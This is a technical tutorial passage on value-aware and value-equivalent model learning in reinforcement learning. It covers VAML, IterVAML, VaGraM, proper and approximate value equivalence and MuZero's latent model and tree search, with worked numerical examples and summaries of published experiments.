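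The choice of $\mathcal F$ determines how far this departs from ordinary prediction. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 10, model 1's largest error is 1, which occurs when a function assigns 10 to A and 0 to B. Model 2's largest error is 10, which occurs when a function assigns 10 to A and C and 0 to B, so model 1 now has the lower loss. But if $\mathcal F$ contains only functions that rise or fall by equal steps from A to B to C, model 2 has no error on any of them and again has the lower loss. In an extreme case given by Farahmand, $\mathcal F$ contains only constant functions, so every model has zero loss, however badly it predicts.

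As in the simulation lemma, the worst-case error for one state and action is at most the largest absolute value of any function in $\mathcal F$ times the total misplaced probability $\sum_{s'}|p-\tilde p|$. That sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions. A model with near-perfect likelihood therefore also has a low value-aware loss. However, a low value-aware loss does not require near-perfect likelihood, and VAML is designed to take advantage of this when a model is too small to predict everything.

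Training is difficult because it has to repeat the search for the worst value function for every state and action. For value functions that are linear in a fixed set of features, Farahmand and colleagues derived a formula for the gradient. For neural networks, the search is a hard optimisation problem. The worst case is also pessimistic, because the search includes value functions that the agent's experience has already ruled out.

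### One iteration of IterVAML

Farahmand's 2018 method, iterative VAML or IterVAML, replaces the worst case with the agent's current value estimate. It is based on value iteration, a planning method that starts with a guess of the values and repeatedly applies a Bellman update, each time assuming the best action. In round $k$ the update needs only the expected next value under the current estimate $\hat v_k$. A model that gets this right is good enough for round $k$, even if it would not be for round $k+1$, because the agent retrains the model before then.

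The following full iteration starts from model 1 and uses the A-B-C action, a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

1. **Sample a transition.** The agent acts in the real environment and records the state, the action, the reward and the next state, which happens to be C. The record joins the data from earlier rounds.
2. **Predict.** For the same state and action, the model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.
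3. **Compare values.** The current estimate puts C at 10. The model's expected next value is 5.5, so the squared difference is 20.25.
4. **Update the model.** A gradient step shifts probability towards states with higher values. A transition to A would have pushed the other way. Over all the recorded transitions, the training minimises
$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\Big(\hat v_k(s') - \sum_{x}\tilde p(x|s,a)\,\hat v_k(x)\Big)^2$$
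and with equal numbers of A and C, the minimum is at an expected next value of 5.
5. **Update the value function.** The target for this state and action is the reward plus the discounted prediction, 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The agent computes such a target for every recorded state and action and fits a new function $\hat q_{k+1}(s,a)$ to them by regression. The new value of a state, $\hat v_{k+1}(s)$, is the value of its best action, and the new policy takes that action. Then the agent goes back to step 1.

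The loss in step 4 never reaches zero here, because no model can remove the spread of the real outcomes. Over equal numbers of A and C, that spread gives a model with the right expected value an average loss of 25. Model 1 averages 25.25, and the extra 0.25 is the value-aware loss from the table. The loss therefore ranks models correctly if step 3 uses the model's expected value, but it is biased if step 3 uses a single random draw from the model.

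Many models pass this test, since the true probabilities, model 2 and every mixture of the two all give 5. A model that passes for every state and action gives the same Bellman update of $\hat v_k$ as the environment. This is the simplest case of what Grimm and colleagues call value equivalence.

### What the theory guarantees

Farahmand's paper has no experiments, but it does bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Let $e_k$ be the model's error in expected next value in round $k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ the error of the regression in step 5, both as root-mean-square averages over the data. After $K$ rounds, the average shortfall is at most

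$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,\bar C\,\max_{k}\big(\varepsilon_k+\gamma\, e_k\big) + 2\gamma^{K}R_{\max}\Big]$$

The last term shrinks as the rounds go on. Errors about irrelevant details don't appear, since $e_k$ counts only errors in value. But the factor in front is 180 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and $\bar C$ measures coverage as the earlier $C$ does, except over every state and action that any sequence of policies could reach. The new loss therefore needs coverage as much as the likelihood loss does.

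A second theorem covers the model-fitting step. As the data grow, the squared value error of the fitted model approaches that of the best available model, with no extra multiplying factor. IterVAML has an advantage over the worst-case version here because a small model has to suit only one value function at a time. The proof assumes that this value function is fixed before the data arrive and that every round uses fresh data, whereas the actual algorithm pools its data and estimates the value function from that same pool.

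### Failures with neural networks

Lovatto and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, tried value-aware training in agents that learn two networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. They had difficulty getting the combination to work. Plain maximum likelihood often performed better and needed less computation. They concluded that the theoretical guarantees of value-aware training do not ensure better performance in continuous domains.

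*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) independently reproduced the poor results and attributed them to stale value estimates. Its version of the loss uses the policy's value inside the model, which changes whenever the model does. The usual training loop updates the model many times before updating the value network, so the later model updates use outdated values. Modhe and colleagues periodically refitted the value network while training the model. Value-aware losses then came close to likelihood on most of their simulated robot tasks and beat it on some. The refitting helped, but roughly matching likelihood is a modest result for a loss that is supposed to suit the task better.

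Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with training a model on its value errors. A value network learns from states that the agent has visited. Its output for other states is arbitrary, and for one of them it may happen to match the value of the real next state. A flexible model can reach zero loss by predicting that state. When the value network changes, the match disappears, and the model's prediction may be so far from any real state that gradient steps no longer lead back.

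They tested this on Pendulum, a task in which a weak motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. They first trained an agent without a model and saved its value function every 200 steps. Then they trained models on states drawn evenly from the whole state space, switching to the next saved value function every 1,000 model updates. A linear model stayed stable, and the value-aware loss gave it the lowest value error of the three losses tested. A small neural network with 16 hidden units converged on the first value function but diverged soon after the switch. It had settled on predicting states that the pendulum cannot reach.

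The value functions in this test came from a separate agent, so a feedback loop between model and values cannot have caused the divergence. Sparse data cannot have caused it either, because the samples covered the whole state space. The remaining explanation is the loss itself, combined with a model flexible enough to exploit it.

Adding ordinary squared error with a weight of 0.01 stabilised IterVAML on the Pendulum task, but IterVAML still failed to balance the pole on cartpole.

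### Weighting errors by the slope of the value function

The remedy that Voelcker and colleagues proposed, the value-gradient weighted model loss or VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. It assumes that the model predicts a single next state $f(s,a)$ and that this lies close to the recorded one, $s'$. Near $s'$ the value function is roughly a sloping plane, so the error in value is roughly

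$$\hat v(f(s,a))-\hat v(s') \;\approx\; \sum_j g_j\,\big(f_j(s,a)-s'_j\big), \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial s_j}(s')$$

where $j$ runs over the numbers that describe a state. Squaring this gives a loss that needs only slopes at recorded states, where the value network has had training.

That loss still has a flaw, because errors in different numbers can cancel. Suppose the slopes are 3 and 1. A prediction that is off by 1 in the first number and −3 in the second has a loss of (3 − 3)² = 0. So does one that is off by 100 and −300, although the flat approximation means nothing at that distance. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding them up:

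$$\mathcal L_{\text{VaGraM}} = \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\;\sum_j g_j^2\,\big(f_j(s,a)-s'_j\big)^2$$

The two predictions now have losses of 18 and 180,000. Up to a constant factor, this loss is an upper bound on the version that allows cancelling.

The result is ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each number at each recorded transition. If a number has no effect on value, its slope is near zero, so errors in predicting it add little to the loss. Wang, Fan and Huang's relevance weights for the gridworld work in a similar way, but they are fixed for the whole task, whereas VaGraM recomputes its weights from the agent's value estimate. A drawback is that far fewer models have zero loss under VaGraM than under IterVAML. In a deterministic environment where no slope is zero, only the true next state has zero loss, so a model with enough capacity learns the same predictions as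 it would with ordinary squared error. The derivation also assumes little randomness in the environment.

The main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The learning algorithm was an existing Dyna-style one whose model is a set of seven networks. With networks of the usual size, four layers of 200 units, VaGraM and likelihood training did equally well. Voelcker and colleagues then tried smaller networks, with either three or two layers of 64 units. VaGraM performed almost as well as before, but with the smallest likelihood-trained models the robot could not stay upright even briefly.

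A second test kept the networks at full size and added irrelevant numbers to the robot's observations that jumped in hard-to-predict ways. Five of these did little harm to either method. With 15, VaGraM earned much more reward than likelihood training. With 20, neither method could reliably keep the robot up, because the value network could no longer distinguish the relevant numbers from the rest, and a value-aware loss depends on that distinction.

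Part of VaGraM's advantage with small networks comes from using squared error instead of likelihood. A small model trained on plain squared error also did better than the likelihood-trained one, which had to predict a spread as well as a next state. The value weights contribute something too, since VaGraM earned more reward than both, and plain squared error failed along with likelihood training on the test with many distractions.

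The results are weaker on standard robot tasks with full-size networks. After publication, Voelcker and colleagues found a bug in their code and replaced these experiments. In the corrected runs, VaGraM matches likelihood training on half-cheetah and a two-legged walker but is unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot. They had already clipped the steepest 5% of value gradients to prevent this, but on Ant the gradients varied too sharply from one data point to the next for clipping to be enough. Normalising the value network fixed the instability but worsened performance on half-cheetah and the walker.

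### Comparing values in a latent state

If steep and uneven value functions cause the problem, another option is to change the space in which the model predicts. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) did this for IterVAML in *λ-models*. They noticed that MuZero, whose loss is closely related, had worked well with a latent state, while the failed attempts at IterVAML had all predicted raw observations.

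In their version an encoder network turns each observation into a latent state $z$. The model starts from the first latent state of a recorded sequence and predicts the next five, $\hat z_1$ to $\hat z_5$, from the recorded actions. Leaving aside a slight discount on later steps, the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Big[\big(\hat v(\hat z_j)-\hat v(z_j)\big)^2+\big(\hat r_{j-1}-r_{j-1}\big)^2+\big\|\hat z_j-z_j\big\|^2\Big]$$

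The first term is IterVAML, extended over several steps because correct one-step values were not enough for good performance. The second trains the reward prediction. The third is a self-prediction loss, which pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the state actually reached. It penalises the kind of prediction that made the pendulum model diverge, one far from the actual state.

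With this loss, IterVAML trained stably and performed about as well as MuZero's loss in deterministic tasks. Voelcker and colleagues found that runs with the latent state performed better than runs without it. They conclude that the earlier failures probably came from poor choices in building the model rather than a limitation of the algorithm.

The comparison shows only that a latent state helps IterVAML when the self-prediction term is also present, because every run included that term. The latent state also helped a baseline with no value-aware term, so its benefit is not specific to value-aware training. With both the latent state and the self-prediction term removed, IterVAML diverged in all eight runs, and none got past 100,000 steps. The paper describes the self-prediction term as necessary. The combination that worked was therefore a value-aware loss and a prediction loss in a learned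 latent space.

The benefit of adding the value-aware term to that recipe depends on the task. On three simulated robots with full-size models, it gave a decisive gain over self-prediction alone only for the hardest, a running humanoid. With smaller models, IterVAML beat the baseline on the two easier robots, but its returns were unstable. Voelcker and colleagues found no deterministic task where a value-aware loss did harm, so they call it always preferable. However, 500,000 steps took 7 hours 45 minutes with IterVAML, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes with self-prediction alone.

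A small experiment in the same paper shows the effect of capacity more cleanly. It used 16 randomly generated problems with 50 states each, a fixed policy, and 100,000 transitions spread evenly over the states. A setting $k$ controlled the model's flexibility. The table gives the average error in the resulting value function for problems where each state's most likely successor has a probability of 0.75.

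| Flexibility $k$ | IterVAML | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

At $k = 50$ the model can represent everything and the choice of loss makes no difference, while at $k = 1$ it can represent so little that neither loss gives a usable value function. In between, IterVAML's error is as little as a sixth of the error from likelihood. This pattern matches the 2017 argument's prediction and the Hopper results. However, evenly spread data and a fixed policy are favourable conditions that an agent collecting its own data does not have.

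*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) describes IterVAML as uncommon in empirical work. MuZero's loss, by contrast, has spread from board and video games to robot control.

### Matching policy gradients

Some agents improve their policy by taking small steps along the policy gradient instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. The policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters so that expected reward rises fastest. For these agents, Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-aware Model Learning For Policy Gradient Methods*, derived losses that train the model to give the same policy gradient as the real environment. Value errors then matter only if they change this gradient. If a model overrates every action in a state by the same amount, that state's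 contribution to the gradient is unchanged, because the gradient depends on the differences between the actions' values. In the delivery example, overrating both the aisle and the ramp by 3 would do no harm, but overrating only the aisle could change the policy in the wrong direction. In their 2022 review of related methods, Voelcker and colleagues judged that this approach has scaling problems similar to VAML's and that nobody had shown strong results with it outside toy settings.

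## Which models count as equivalent for planning

IterVAML's model only has to be accurate for one value function at a time. An agent that compares many policies inside a single model needs more than this. To define what it needs, Grimm and colleagues (2020) start from the policies and functions the agent will plan with, and count two models as equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them.

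Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal V$ a set of functions that give each state a number. These functions can be value functions but don't have to be. A model $(\tilde r,\tilde p)$ is value equivalent to the environment with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V$$

where $\mathcal T_\pi$ is the environment's Bellman operator and $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the model's. In words, one Bellman update must give the same answer in the model as in reality, in every state, for every pairing of a policy from $\Pi$ with a function from $\mathcal V$.

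### How policies and functions narrow the choice

Enlarging either the set of policies or the set of functions can shrink the class of acceptable models but not expand it, because any model that passes the larger set of tests also passes the original set. The true environment passes every test.

The A-B-C action, which leads to A or C with equal probability and never to B, shows how quickly the class can shrink. With values of 0, 5 and 10, the true expected next value is 5. A model with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ must therefore satisfy

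$$5p_B+10p_C=5,\qquad p_A+p_B+p_C=1$$

Together these give $p_A=p_C$. The acceptable models form a line from the true probabilities to model 2, which always predicts B. Now suppose the agent also considers a policy that earns nothing after reaching B, so the values of A, B and C under this policy are 0, 0 and 10. The true expected value is still 5, and a model must have $p_C=0.5$ to match it. The true model is the only point on the line that does.

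| | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected value with (0, 5, 10) | Expected value with (0, 0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 0 |

Some functions are redundant as tests of a model. Grimm and colleagues show that, when the rewards are known, a model that passes for a set of functions also passes for every weighted sum of them. For example, a model that is right about (0, 5, 10) is also right about (0, 10, 20), which is twice as large. Policies combine in the same way, with weights that can differ between states. A set containing one policy for each action, which always takes that action, therefore covers all policies.

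When equivalence is required for all policies and all functions, only the true environment qualifies. For a policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$, applying the Bellman update to a function that is zero everywhere gives the reward $r(s,a)$. Applying it to a function that is 1 in state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere gives $r(s,a)+\gamma\,p(s'|s,a)$, which then determines the transition probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state determines the whole environment. If the agent's models are too limited to include the true environment, none of them qualifies. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) describes the same progression in reverse, with the class of acceptable models growing as the sets of policies and functions get smaller.

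For a finite environment with known rewards, the 2020 paper also bounds how much of the transition model is still undetermined:

$$\dim\big[\mathbb P(\Pi,\mathcal V)\big]\;\le\;|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big)$$

Here $\mathbb P(\Pi,\mathcal V)$ is the set of acceptable transition models, and its dimension is the number of values that can still vary independently. There are $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. The number of policies is $m$, assuming that no policy's action probabilities in any state are a weighted sum of the others', so $m$ is at most $|\mathcal A|$. The number of functions is $k$, assuming that none is a weighted sum of the others, so $k$ is at most $|\mathcal S|$.

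The number of policies and the number of functions multiply because the model is tested on every pairing of the two. For a gridworld with 68 states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 18,224 free entries. Four policies and 20 functions lower the bound to 13,056. A single policy lowers it only to 13,872, even with 68 independent functions, the maximum possible. If that policy always takes the same action in a given state, the other three actions there are untested, so about three quarters of the model can be anything.

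The bound is slightly loose because it leaves out the constraint that probabilities sum to one. For the A-B-C action, it gives two free values after one function and one after two functions, but the correct counts are one and zero.

### Comparisons with likelihood under limited capacity

A small example from the 2020 paper shows how a likelihood-trained model with limited capacity can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. The agent is either at home or in one of two other places, X and Y. It earns a reward of 1 whenever a step ends at home, including when it stays there. From X and Y it always goes home. At home it has two actions, and the better one is more likely to keep it there. The models are limited in that they must give home and Y the same probability for each action at home.

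| | Action 1: home, X, Y | Action 2: home, X, Y | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |
| Likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 |
| Value-equivalence model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |

The value-equivalence model came from minimising the error in the Bellman updates of a single function, which is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. One function is enough here because X and Y always have the same value. No allowed model can match the true 0.6 probability of being at home after action 1, but 0.5 is close enough for the agent to choose correctly. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking action 1 is worth 7.06 from home, compared with 6.10 for action 2. The model is very poor at predicting where the agent goes, because it gives zero probability to X, which follows action 1 40% of the time, and 0.5 to Y, which never follows it.

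Grimm and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on three larger tasks. In Four Rooms, a gridworld, the agent has to find its way between rooms to a corner with a reward. In Catch, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The third task was cartpole. For each task, they collected transitions by choosing actions at random, fitted a model, planned with it, and measured the resulting policy's performance in the real environment. They limited the rank of the transition tables in Four Rooms and Catch, which in effect forces every transition to pass through a small number of intermediate groups. For cartpole, they put a similar limit on the layers of a neural network.

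In Four Rooms and Catch, one set of comparisons used the true value functions of randomly generated policies as $\mathcal V$. The value-equivalent models did better at every capacity tested, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. The setup favoured value equivalence, because a learning agent does not know any policy's true value function. The training data also came from random actions, so it covered every action, whereas an agent pursuing its own goal would neglect many of them.

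A second set of comparisons used functions the agent could represent, so it didn't require true values. Value-equivalent models did better in most of these comparisons too, including on cartpole, although there they were compared with a network trained on squared error rather than likelihood. Using these functions is theoretically justified when the agent's value estimates are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, because a model that predicts each feature correctly also correctly predicts every value function the agent can express. For example, if an agent groups states into ten clusters, the model only has to get the probabilities of moving between clusters right.

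### Equivalence over many steps

One-step equivalence has an awkward limit. If a designer doesn't know which functions will matter and includes all of them, the model has to describe everything, which defeats the purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, addressed this by comparing the results of several Bellman updates instead of one. A model is order-$k$ value equivalent if

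$$\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v=\mathcal T^{\,k}_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V$$

where $\mathcal T^{\,k}_\pi$ means $k$ updates in a row. The intermediate results can differ as long as the final ones agree.

Their proofs use an environment like a tram going round three stops. The tram earns a reward of 1 when it leaves the first stop and 0 when it leaves the others. In the model, the tram never moves, and at every step it collects a small reward that depends on its stop. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

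| Stop | Real reward for leaving | Model's reward for standing still | Value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.32 |

Starting from a guess of zero, one Bellman update gives 1, 0 and 0 in the environment and 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33 in the model. After three updates, both give 1, 0.81 and 0.90. The real tram returns to where it started after three steps, so the model and environment would also agree after three updates from any other starting guess. The model is therefore order-3 equivalent for all functions, although it is wrong about every movement.

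A model that is equivalent over three steps is also equivalent over six or nine, but not necessarily over four. In general, the order-$k$ class is contained in the order-$K$ class when $k$ divides $K$, provided that $\mathcal V$ includes every function the updates produce from its members. Every order-one model therefore belongs to every higher-order class, but those classes can also contain models that fail the one-step test.

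Since repeated updates converge to the policy's value function, the requirement for an unlimited number of updates becomes

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ inside the model. Grimm and colleagues call this proper value equivalence. It no longer needs a set of functions, because each policy has exactly one value function.

Proper value equivalence can also be written as a one-step condition, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v_\pi=v_\pi$ for each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$. This condition pairs each policy only with its own value function. It is therefore much weaker than the original one-step requirement, which also pairs each policy with every other function in $\mathcal V$, including functions that are not the value function of any policy.

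### How many models survive

The tram has only one action, so it has only one policy. Even with every policy included, the class of proper value-equivalent models contains both the true environment and the model in which nothing moves. This class can therefore contain several models where one-step equivalence with all functions would allow only one.

Models that give the correct values can also differ in details that don't affect those values. In the delivery example, the lighting in the warehouse changes but affects neither the rewards nor the robot's movements. If no policy in $\Pi$ depends on the lighting, a model in which the lights are always off and one in which they are always on both give every policy in $\Pi$ its correct value. Neither model satisfies one-step equivalence with all functions, because one of those functions is 1 when the lights are on and 0 when they are off.

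This second example depends on the choice of policies. A policy that took the ramp when the lights were on and the aisle when they were off would earn more or less depending on the lighting. A model with the lights stuck off could then misestimate that policy's value from any earlier point on the route. If the set includes every possible policy, even a detail that seems irrelevant can matter.

The number of surviving models depends on how much the policies' value functions vary. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model must satisfy

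$$\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,v_\pi(s')=v_\pi(s)$$

for every deterministic policy $\pi$ in the set that takes $a$ in $s$. (A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.) The tram supplies one equation per state, and many combinations of reward and probabilities satisfy it. In an environment where every state offers a choice that changes the outcome, different policies supply many different equations, and together they may leave only the true environment. The larger class is therefore a possibility that some environments offer, and designers can't count on it in all of them.

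### Why any surviving model is good enough

If several models count as equivalent, the agent doesn't have to work out which one is true. Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment, as long as $\Pi$ contains all policies. Including all deterministic policies is enough, because a Markov decision process of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy.

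To prove this, let $\tilde\pi^*$ be the deterministic policy that the planner picks, so no other deterministic policy has a higher value in the model from any starting state. The model's values for all deterministic policies are their true values, so no other deterministic policy does better in reality either.

Considering only deterministic policies can enlarge the class further. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states in which the model and the environment differ in the outcome of one action. Every deterministic policy has the same value in both, because it cannot go back and forth between two of the states. A stochastic policy can, and its value in the model differs from its value in the environment. An agent that only needs an optimal policy can ignore this difference.

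### Trained models in Four Rooms

Grimm and colleagues tested these ideas in a larger version of Four Rooms, with 104 states. The agent chooses to move up, down, left or right. It moves in that direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and it receives a reward of 1 for entering the top right square.

In one experiment, 120 randomly initialised models were trained for each of the orders 1, 30, 40, 50, 60 and infinity, where infinity corresponds to proper value equivalence. Each model received 500,000 updates using 100,000 randomly generated policies. To compare the trained models, each one's rewards and transition probabilities were listed as a vector, and the vectors were plotted in two dimensions. As the order increased, the models were farther apart, and the range of models that led to optimal plans also grew. The theorem covers only part of this trend because it applies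 only when one order divides the other, and 30 does not divide 40 or 50.

Grimm and colleagues then picked one of the proper value-equivalent models at random and ran the environment's optimal policy in it 5,000 times. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real gridworld. They say the model still gives every policy the same value as the environment does, because its wrong movements balance out. Model 2's false prediction of B gives the right value for the same reason. The gridworld model received a finite amount of training on a sample of policies, so its values are probably very close to the true ones rather than exactly equal.

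The model works for choosing a route to the rewarded square, although someone watching this simulation could reasonably think it was broken. If the task changed to avoiding a particular square on the way, the diagonal moves could matter a great deal, because the model was never trained to simulate the agent's path accurately.

A further experiment limited the rank of the transition tables, from the full 104 down to 20, and compared training on deterministic policies with training on policies that randomise in some states. As capacity fell, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than the others. This fits the theory, since a small model trained on deterministic policies has fewer requirements to meet.

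However, Grimm and colleagues obtained the policies for this experiment by running policy iteration, a standard method of repeated improvement, in the true environment. They started from random policies and continued until they reached the optimal one. They stored the policies produced along the way and made variations by changing the actions chosen in 10% of the states. The models therefore learned from the values of policies at and around the optimum, a collection that an agent cannot assemble until it has found a good policy.

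### Leaving one policy out

The optimality proof relies on the model being accurate for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues show why this requirement is hard to relax by considering what happens if it excludes just one policy.

1. Start with the set of all deterministic policies and remove one.
2. Take any model that gives the correct value for every policy still in the set. It meets the definition of proper value equivalence for that set, but nothing requires it to give the correct value for the missing policy.
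3. Suppose the missing policy happens to be the only optimal one in the environment, and the model undervalues it so much that another policy looks best.
4. A planner using the model then picks that other policy. Since the missing policy was the only optimal one, the planner's choice is worse.

The delivery robot chooses only between the aisle, worth 6.2, and the ramp, worth 7, so there are only two deterministic policies. If the ramp policy is removed, a model that has the aisle route exactly right but values the ramp at 3 counts as properly value equivalent. The planner then chooses the aisle and earns 0.8 less on every trip. More training on the aisle policy cannot help, because the loss is already zero.

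Including the optimal policy in the set does not ensure that the planner will choose it. Suppose the set contains only the ramp policy. The model must then assign the ramp a value of 7, but it could assign the aisle a value of 9, and the planner would choose the aisle and earn 6.2. The model's values must be accurate for a good policy and must not be too high for bad ones, so the guarantee covers all deterministic policies, including terrible ones.

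There are $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ deterministic policies, or about $4\times10^{62}$ for the larger Four Rooms environment, which has four actions and 104 states. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the condition for all of them is not feasible. One-step equivalence needs only four policies in this environment, but covering every value function that might come up may require so many functions that only the true environment qualifies as equivalent.

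Grimm and colleagues conclude that this is the largest class that guarantees optimal planning without additional information about the environment or the agent. The condition about additional information matters because policies share parts. If the robot could also choose between driving on and waiting once it was in the aisle, two of the four deterministic policies would take the ramp. Removing one of those two would leave the other in the set, so the model would still have to put the ramp at 7. In a large environment, removing one policy from an otherwise complete set will often leave the requirements on the model unchanged.

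Real agents, though, have the values of only a few policies, nowhere near a complete set. These policies are usually similar, and quite possibly none of them ever takes the ramp. The 2021 paper links MuZero's training loss to proper value equivalence for only one policy, the agent's current one. As a result, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, training only on value targets does nothing to keep a model accurate once the policy changes.

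### Equivalence with errors allowed

Everything so far assumes exact agreement, which no trained model of a complicated environment achieves. Grimm and colleagues left two problems for future work: the role of approximation, and guarantees for arbitrary sets of policies and functions. In *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), Grimm, Barreto and Singh solved much of the first and part of the second by adding an error tolerance $\epsilon$. A model now qualifies if its Bellman updates are off by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, for every policy and function in the chosen sets.

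The basic result is that if the model's value for every policy is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the policy with the highest value under the model is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best policy. The proof uses the same reasoning as the bound by You and colleagues on the cost of a plan.

An agent usually has only estimates of the value functions it trains its model on. Let $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ be the largest error in those estimates, and let $\epsilon$ be the model's largest error in the $k$-step updates it was trained on. Writing $v^*$ for the best achievable value and $\tilde\pi^*$ for the policy that is optimal in the model, the loss in any state is at most

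$$v^*(s)-v_{\tilde\pi^*}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\big(\epsilon+2\gamma^k\epsilon_{\text{approx}}\big)}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a model error of 0.1 and an estimation error of 0.5, the bound is 20 for one-step updates and about 1.4 for ten-step updates. The one-step bound is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no policy's value can then exceed 10. More steps help because discounting reduces the influence of the inaccurate estimates. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of long updates, because small one-step errors can build up to about 6.5 times their size over ten steps, which makes it harder to keep the model error at 0.1.

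A more general version of the bound covers sets of functions that include no value functions. This version grows with the distance from each true value function to the nearest combination of functions in the set. A larger set comes closer to the true value functions, but a small model will fit each function in it less accurately.

Grimm and colleagues looked for this trade-off in Four Rooms. They varied the maximum rank of the transition tables from 1 to 101 and the number of functions from 1 to 19. Each function assigned random values to the states. For some of the smallest models, training on fewer functions led to better plans. This fits Farahmand's reason for preferring IterVAML to the worst-case loss. It also means that the advice to make the sets of policies and functions as large as possible is clearly right only for a model with capacity to spare.

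The 2022 bounds allow for errors in the model and in the value estimates, and they hold for any number of steps and any set of functions. They still require the error to be small for all policies. If the set of policies contains only the aisle policy, the robot's model has zero error, but the robot loses 0.8 by relying on it.

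## How MuZero trains and searches its latent model

MuZero is the best-known agent whose model predicts only what its planner uses. It appeared in 2019, a year before Grimm and colleagues' first paper on value equivalence. It learns from games it plays itself, so its training data cover only its own current and recent behaviour.

### The three functions

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor at DeepMind, looked ahead using a perfect simulator of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the simulator with three learned functions:

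$$z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (\hat r^k,z^k)=g(z^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (P^k,\hat v^k)=f(z^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy prior, which gives each action a probability, and an estimate of the state's value. The superscript counts imagined steps, so $z^3$ is the latent state after three imagined actions.

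In Go, $h$ receives the last eight board positions. In Atari video games, it receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, because an action may have no visible effect. The model receives no observations after computing $z^0$, and $g$ is deterministic, returning a single next latent state for each action.

### One decision

To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one node at a time. The root is $z^0$, each branch is an action and each node is a latent state. One simulation has three steps:

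1. From the root, follow the branch with the highest score at each node until you reach a branch with no node at its end.
2. Apply $g$ once to get the reward and latent state for that branch, and $f$ once to get the new node's policy prior and value.
3. Go back up the path. For each branch, add up the discounted rewards from there on and the discounted value of the new node, and average the total into the branch's estimate.

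For the delivery robot at the dock, a first simulation of the aisle gives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

The score in step 1 is

$$\bar Q(z,a)+P(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(1.25+\log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b)+19653}{19652}\right)$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the branch's average estimate, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1, and $N$ is the number of visits. The last bracket rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so the bonus is largest for actions with a high prior and few visits.

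With a small search budget, the prior can determine whether the search tries an action at all. Suppose the aisle's rescaled value estimate stays at 0.8 and the untried ramp's estimate starts at 0. If the ramp's prior probability is 0.5, the search tries it after three visits to the aisle, but if it is 0.1, the search takes 58 visits to get there. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games but only 50 in Atari, so with the Atari budget and the lower prior, the search would end without trying the ramp.

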